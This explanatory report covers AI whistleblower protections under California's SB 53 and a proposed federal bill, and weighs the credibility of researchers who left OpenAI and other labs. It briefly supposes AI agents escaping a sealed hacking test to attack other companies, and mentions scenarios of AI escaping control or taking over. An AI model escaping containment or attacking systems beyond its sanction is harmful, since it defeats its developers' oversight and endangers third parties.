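SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Employees who reasonably believe that an executive's public reassurance breaks this rule are therefore protected if they report it to the authorities. A company can defend a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Vague or optimistic phrases of the kind Coxon complained about would often meet that standard.

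When employees report a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that most staff whose work relates to safety probably qualify, but a court may have to decide. Contractors don't qualify because the legislature removed them from an earlier version of the bill, as the California Assembly analysis noted.

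The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't qualify, whatever its size.

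Covered employees can report such a danger to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague empowered to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says the company must update the employee every month and send summaries of reports to its officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to send it to that person, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains.

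The quarterly summaries could give directors some of the information that Toner says her board lacked. The company still writes the summaries, but it would now take a legal risk if it left out a serious warning.

Employees may use the internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it, which is a higher standard. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if an employee makes a sincere but poorly supported report and is identified, the company could punish them without breaking this part of the law.

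The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliating, which is 0.002% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer the law counts as large. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, since an employee can win damages and legal fees. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to justify the dismissal. But even a successful report may not lead to anything, because the Attorney General has no clear power to intervene if the danger doesn't involve a violation of the law.

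It is too early to know whether SB 53 works. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of anonymised information about reports from covered employees. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because staff might have few serious worries or be too afraid to report them.

### The proposed federal law

Existing federal law gives AI employees little protection for reporting dangers that are legal. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that employees of publicly traded companies may be protected if they report fraud against investors. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, joined by two other Republican senators and three Democrats.

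The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety. They could report a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

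Under the bill, people could report concerns to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. Anyone punished for doing so would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a federal court if the Secretary did not decide within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back and twice the lost pay. No contract could take these rights away, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not stop someone from reporting to the government.

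Double back pay may not cover what people paid largely in shares lose when they are dismissed. For example, a researcher with a $300,000 salary might lose $2 million in unvested equity. After a year out of work, they would receive $600,000 in back pay, but a court might not restore the equity as well. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that the bill should mention equity explicitly and cover the staff of outside evaluators, who often work with a developer under an agreement but aren't its employees or contractors.

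The closest evidence that such laws work comes from finance. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). But the AI bill offers no rewards, so it would probably attract fewer reports than the SEC's programme.

Grassley's AI whistleblower bill was still pending on November 5, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. If Congress doesn't pass his bill before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce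 it.

A package of AI bills in the House would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, and the lawmakers who wrote it hoped for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues say the original draft contained its own whistleblower protections, so staff could end up with more or less protection depending on the final text.

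### A lawful but dangerous test

Suppose a company plans to test how well its agents can hack in a supposedly sealed environment. A safety researcher finds that the agents could probably get out and attack other companies, but her manager decides to go ahead. She reports the plan, which breaks no law, to a federal agency, and the company fires her.

Under SB 53, she is probably a covered employee, and an attack by uncontrolled agents is one of the listed dangers. The harder requirement is that she have reasonable cause to believe a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. She has a good case if the agents might shut down a group of hospitals, but probably not if they seem likely only to steal data from one company. The test is what she could foresee, so her claim wouldn't necessarily fail if the attack turned out to be small,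 but she has to estimate the harm while her job depends on that estimate.

She would have a better chance under the federal bill because she wouldn't need to reach a fixed number. The company would argue it had responded appropriately, perhaps by adding a monitor. Gitau and colleagues fear that even a cosmetic response could defeat a claim. The bill reduces this danger by protecting anyone who reasonably believes the response was inadequate, so she wouldn't have to prove that it was.

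The outcome also depends on who makes the report and who receives it.

| Who reports the test, and to whom | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher, to a manager or federal agency | Protected if the danger reaches the threshold | Probably protected |
| Pretraining researcher, to a federal agency | Probably not protected | Probably protected |
| Contractor, to a federal agency | Not protected, unless a court treats them as an employee | Probably protected |
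| Outside evaluator's employee, to a federal agency | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| Safety researcher, to an outside evaluator or a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected |

Neither would have protected Balesni for sending his proposal to Greenblatt, even if everything in it concerned safety. Bullock and Arnold defend limiting protection to reports made inside the company or to officials, because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee hand trade secrets to a competitor. That is a good reason to exclude newspapers, but a weaker one to exclude evaluators whom the company has already invited in and bound to secrecy.

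The researcher's position in California would change if the company knew she had found a way for its agents to get out but publicly claimed that they couldn't. That claim would be illegal if it was materially misleading about a catastrophic risk. Any employee who reasonably believed it was illegal, including one who had never worked on safety, would be protected in reporting it to the authorities.

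## How far can the departing researchers be believed?

Under SB 53, a court may have to decide whether an employee had reasonable cause to believe there was a danger. Readers of a resignation post have to make a similar judgement, but they can't demand documents. Both the researchers who left and the colleagues who stayed have motives and blind spots.

### Who leaves and who stays

People who distrust a company's leaders are more likely to resign. Suppose a company has 30 safety researchers, 10 of whom distrust its leaders. If 8 of those 10 leave, along with 4 of the other 20, two-thirds of those who left distrust the leaders, compared with a third of the original group. The researchers who stay are unrepresentative in the opposite direction, since only 2 of the remaining 18 distrust the leaders.

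After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. Transformer reported that Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe appeared not to have signed, although Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left the company by mid-May 2024.

The opinions of the people who left therefore don't reliably show how many of their colleagues agreed with them. This matters much less when they describe something they saw, such as how long a test took, because someone with unusual opinions can still report such facts correctly.

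Many of them also belonged to a community that already worried about AI. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that leading researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought this community exaggerated the threat to humanity. Such critics object that much of its funding comes from organisations tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that strongly emphasises preventing human extinction. If the departing researchers already believed in the danger when they were hired, their agreement about it is weaker evidence than if each had discovered it at work.

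### Rivals and campaigns

Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic in 2024. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), posted by a user called akrolsmir, is a copy of the signatures on a staff petition from July 2026. It lists Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, who also left OpenAI in 2024, as Anthropic employees. By then Schulman had moved to the AI company Thinking Machines.

Anyone who works for a competitor may gain if OpenAI's reputation suffers. But a researcher who sincerely thought OpenAI was careless, and still wanted to study the most capable models, would also have had good reason to join Anthropic. The move is therefore weak evidence for or against the researcher's criticism. Criticism of a current employer is more revealing, as when Coxon condemned Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

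Korbak moved in the opposite direction, from Anthropic to OpenAI, and had nothing obvious to gain from criticizing his new employer. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, reports that before OpenAI dismissed him, he posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does".

Kokotajlo has a different interest, because his reputation now depends partly on a forecast. His nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a scenario that ends with AI taking over by 2030. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez said that something like a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. Having such a well-known forecast might tempt him to interpret new evidence in its favour. But after the July 2026 petition, he published new estimates that were considerably more optimistic about how well the world would handle AI, as Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab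 Employee Open Letter*.

There are also fewer critics than the number of open letters suggests. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton both signed the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 and, with Steven Adler, joined the brief by former employees in *Musk v. OpenAI*. Fortune reported that all three also signed another open letter, published less than two weeks after the brief. These documents contain useful arguments, but adding up their signatures would count the same people two or three times.

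### Reasons to believe them

Several of the critics gave up money, or expected to. Kokotajlo refused to sign his exit agreement even though he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth, and Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. By Aschenbrenner's account, which Zvi summarizes in *OpenAI #8*, he turned down equity worth close to $1 million because he would not sign OpenAI's exit documents. These sacrifices are strong evidence that the three men were sincere, though the men could still be wrong.

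Agreement among them is more useful, especially when people with different attitudes to the company report the same specific problem. In August 2024 Kokotajlo, a harsh critic, told Goldman that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI at OpenAI faced a "chilling effect". Two months later Miles Brundage, who left on friendly terms, said the company's limits on what he could publish had become too strict. Meyer pointed out that Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

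The agreement about OpenAI's turn towards products is slightly weaker evidence. Leike described it in a 2024 post and Rosie Campbell in court in 2026, and they had worked on different teams. But Campbell could have read Leike's widely quoted post long before she testified, and hearing a colleague's explanation can change how people remember events. She was under oath, so she probably believed what she said, but the post could still have affected her memory.

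Some of the critics also made concessions that weakened their own case. Brundage encouraged people to keep working at OpenAI, provided they took seriously how their actions would affect its culture. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference there, and that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

Ilya Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", Fortune (2026) reported. But he also said that he had later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Sutskever runs a competing company, so he has an interest in the dispute, but the memo shows that he already held this view of Altman while he was OpenAI's chief scientist.

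Documents and company staff have since confirmed some of the critics' claims, including the threat to vested equity and the one-week testing of GPT-4o, though Meyer's sources said it took nine days. The critics have also got details wrong or left them out. For example, Saunders and Kokotajlo blamed OpenAI for the early release of GPT-4 in India, which Toner attributed to Microsoft.

### Did nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff leave?

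In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. By his figures, nearly half the group had left during the year. He defined AGI safety narrowly, as work on the long-term dangers of very powerful AI, so his count excludes most of the people who made ChatGPT safer for everyday use.

Goldman does not explain in the article how Kokotajlo chose the 30 or whether the 16 included any new recruits. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he must have learned of later departures from public announcements or former colleagues. He still had friends working on AGI safety at the company.

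Kokotajlo's estimate looks about right when roughly checked against the published names. Transformer had identified eight people who had left by mid-May, including Kokotajlo himself, and Goldman named eight more, among them Schulman, Kirchner and Markov. Those 16 departures are slightly more than his figures imply. If another 16 people remained, the group would originally have had about 32 members and lost half of them. However, he may not have counted exactly the same people as the two journalists.

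Transformer also looked at a smaller group, the ten people who had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of grants for Superalignment research, not counting administrative and communications staff. Only three still worked at OpenAI five months later. This tally doesn't depend on Kokotajlo's judgement of who counted as safety staff, but the ten may have been unusually likely to leave because they were closely connected to a team whose two leaders had just resigned.

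The number of departures does not show why people left. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and that he thought people were "individually giving up", but he conceded that he couldn't speak for all of them. OpenAI dismissed at least two of the 16, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, so they did not leave because they had given up. Others may have received better offers elsewhere.

Goldman's article also doesn't give the departure rate for the rest of the company. If 15% of all OpenAI staff left during those months, a group of 30 would normally have lost four or five people, so a loss of 14 would be unusually high. If 40% left, the group would normally have lost 12, and 14 would be close to that. OpenAI could settle this from its personnel records, but it replied with the same general statement about its safety record that it had used in June. It did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or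 give its own.

Journalists also broadened his claim as they repeated it. In October, Meyer wrote that it "had become clear" that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. That is a much broader category than AGI safety staff, and Meyer did not mention that the estimate came from one former employee.

In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, said about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). His count included people who build guardrails, test for dangerous capabilities, write the rules for how models should behave and carry out investigations. He also said other teams were doing some of the research previously done by teams OpenAI had closed.

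Kolter and Kokotajlo could both be right, because a company can hire many people to make its current products safer while fewer people study how to control much more powerful systems. To show that the second group has recovered, OpenAI would have to say how many of the 200 belong to it.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the petition that akrolsmir copied, soon after it appeared on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of "automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

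Zvi reproduced a count by the commentator Andrew Trask from the evening of July 28. Trask used LinkedIn to estimate each company's headcount.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

In October 2026, Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394, or about 3.8% of the same LinkedIn headcount. These percentages probably understate support among researchers, because the headcount includes sales staff, recruiters and other employees who aren't researchers. The other 96% didn't necessarily disagree with the petition. Some may have been busy, unaware of it or reluctant to get involved in politics.

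The senior signatories are more informative than the percentages. They include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer Mark Chen and its head of safety Saachi Jain. All three know a great deal about the company's models and still work there. By signing, they accepted that AI development might speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", which is a large part of what the departing researchers fear.

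But Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and the company publicly endorsed the petition. So an employee could sign it without contradicting OpenAI or accusing it of carelessness.

Some signatories added comments that came closer to the critics' charges. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous, but he had seen how it "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with new models. These comments suggest that people without a grievance also worry about commercial pressure, but none of the three described a safety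 test his company had skipped.

The petition is also not fully independent of the people who left. Wang, Coxon and the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori signed it while employed, and all three had left by the end of October. Wang says she coined the term "pacing". Leike and Markov signed as Anthropic employees. In akrolsmir's copy, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Some may have feared their employers, but others may have wanted to avoid publicity.

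### A colleague who disagreed

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who also worried about AGI, publicly disputed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. He told its signatories that they were making "a serious error". In his view, they were asking for a policy that would let safety staff reveal confidential information whenever they thought it right, and such disclosures could themselves be dangerous. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings.

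Achiam accepted that whistleblowers need some protection, but he wrote that people at the leading AI companies had always been free to discuss the dangers in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't reveal secrets. In the posts that Zvi quoted, he did not deny that OpenAI had rushed its tests or given a team too little compute. He therefore disagreed mainly with the proposed remedy, and his objection doesn't undermine what the critics said they had seen.

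Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, challenged his prediction from her own experience. She said colleagues had invited her into discussions about launches, knowing she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her account shows that a safety researcher can object to a launch without losing colleagues' trust, but it does not cover researchers who later reveal secrets.

Achiam's claim about free speech has mixed support. Korbak wrote, before OpenAI dismissed him, that he was "very happy" to be allowed to criticise the company. Balesni posted while he worked there that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. But OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism by former staff only a few weeks before Achiam wrote, and the current employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter had done so anonymously.

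Achiam has interests too. Three months after his reply, Altman put him in charge of the new Mission Alignment team, and he later became OpenAI's chief futurist, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. He had also supported Altman before. In a thread (Achiam, 2023), he explained that he felt confident signing the letter for Altman's return because the board "did not make a case, at all". This doesn't prove that he was insincere, but readers who discount Leike because he joined a competitor should also allow for Achiam's career and equity at OpenAI.

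After the October 2026 dismissals, former OpenAI employees such as Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry sided with the three researchers. Zvi wrote that no current staff had commented. This pattern would be likely whether or not the dismissals were fair, because employees often avoid discussing a colleague's dismissal in public and former employees can speak more freely. Neither Mishkin nor Sastry claimed to have seen the investigation file.

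### How much weight to give each kind of statement

Experience from other industries is only a partial guide to how often the researchers will be right. Financial whistleblowers, for example, usually report conduct that has already happened, and investigators can check their reports against company accounts and emails. Even if most of these whistleblowers were right, that would be a reason to take seriously a researcher's report of a skipped test, but not a researcher's prediction about superintelligence.

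It is therefore better to weigh each sentence of a resignation post separately than to decide whether to trust its author.

| Kind of statement | Example | Starting weight | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand fact | Saunders says weak security would have let him steal OpenAI's models | High | Access records, or other engineers' accounts |
| Reported conversation | Murati reportedly told Leike that the compute pledge had never been realistic | Medium | Messages from the time, or a denial by either person |
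| Judgement of culture | Leike says safety took "a backseat to shiny products" | Medium if people in different teams agree, low if one person says it | Budgets, test schedules and records of delayed launches |
| Forecast | Coxon thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI | Low as a number | The quality of the argument, and how the person's earlier forecasts turned out |

People who work at AI companies see new models before the public does and know how quickly the research is moving, so they may be good at predicting what AI will be able to do next year. They have no similar advantage in predicting whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system, because nobody has ever worked with one.
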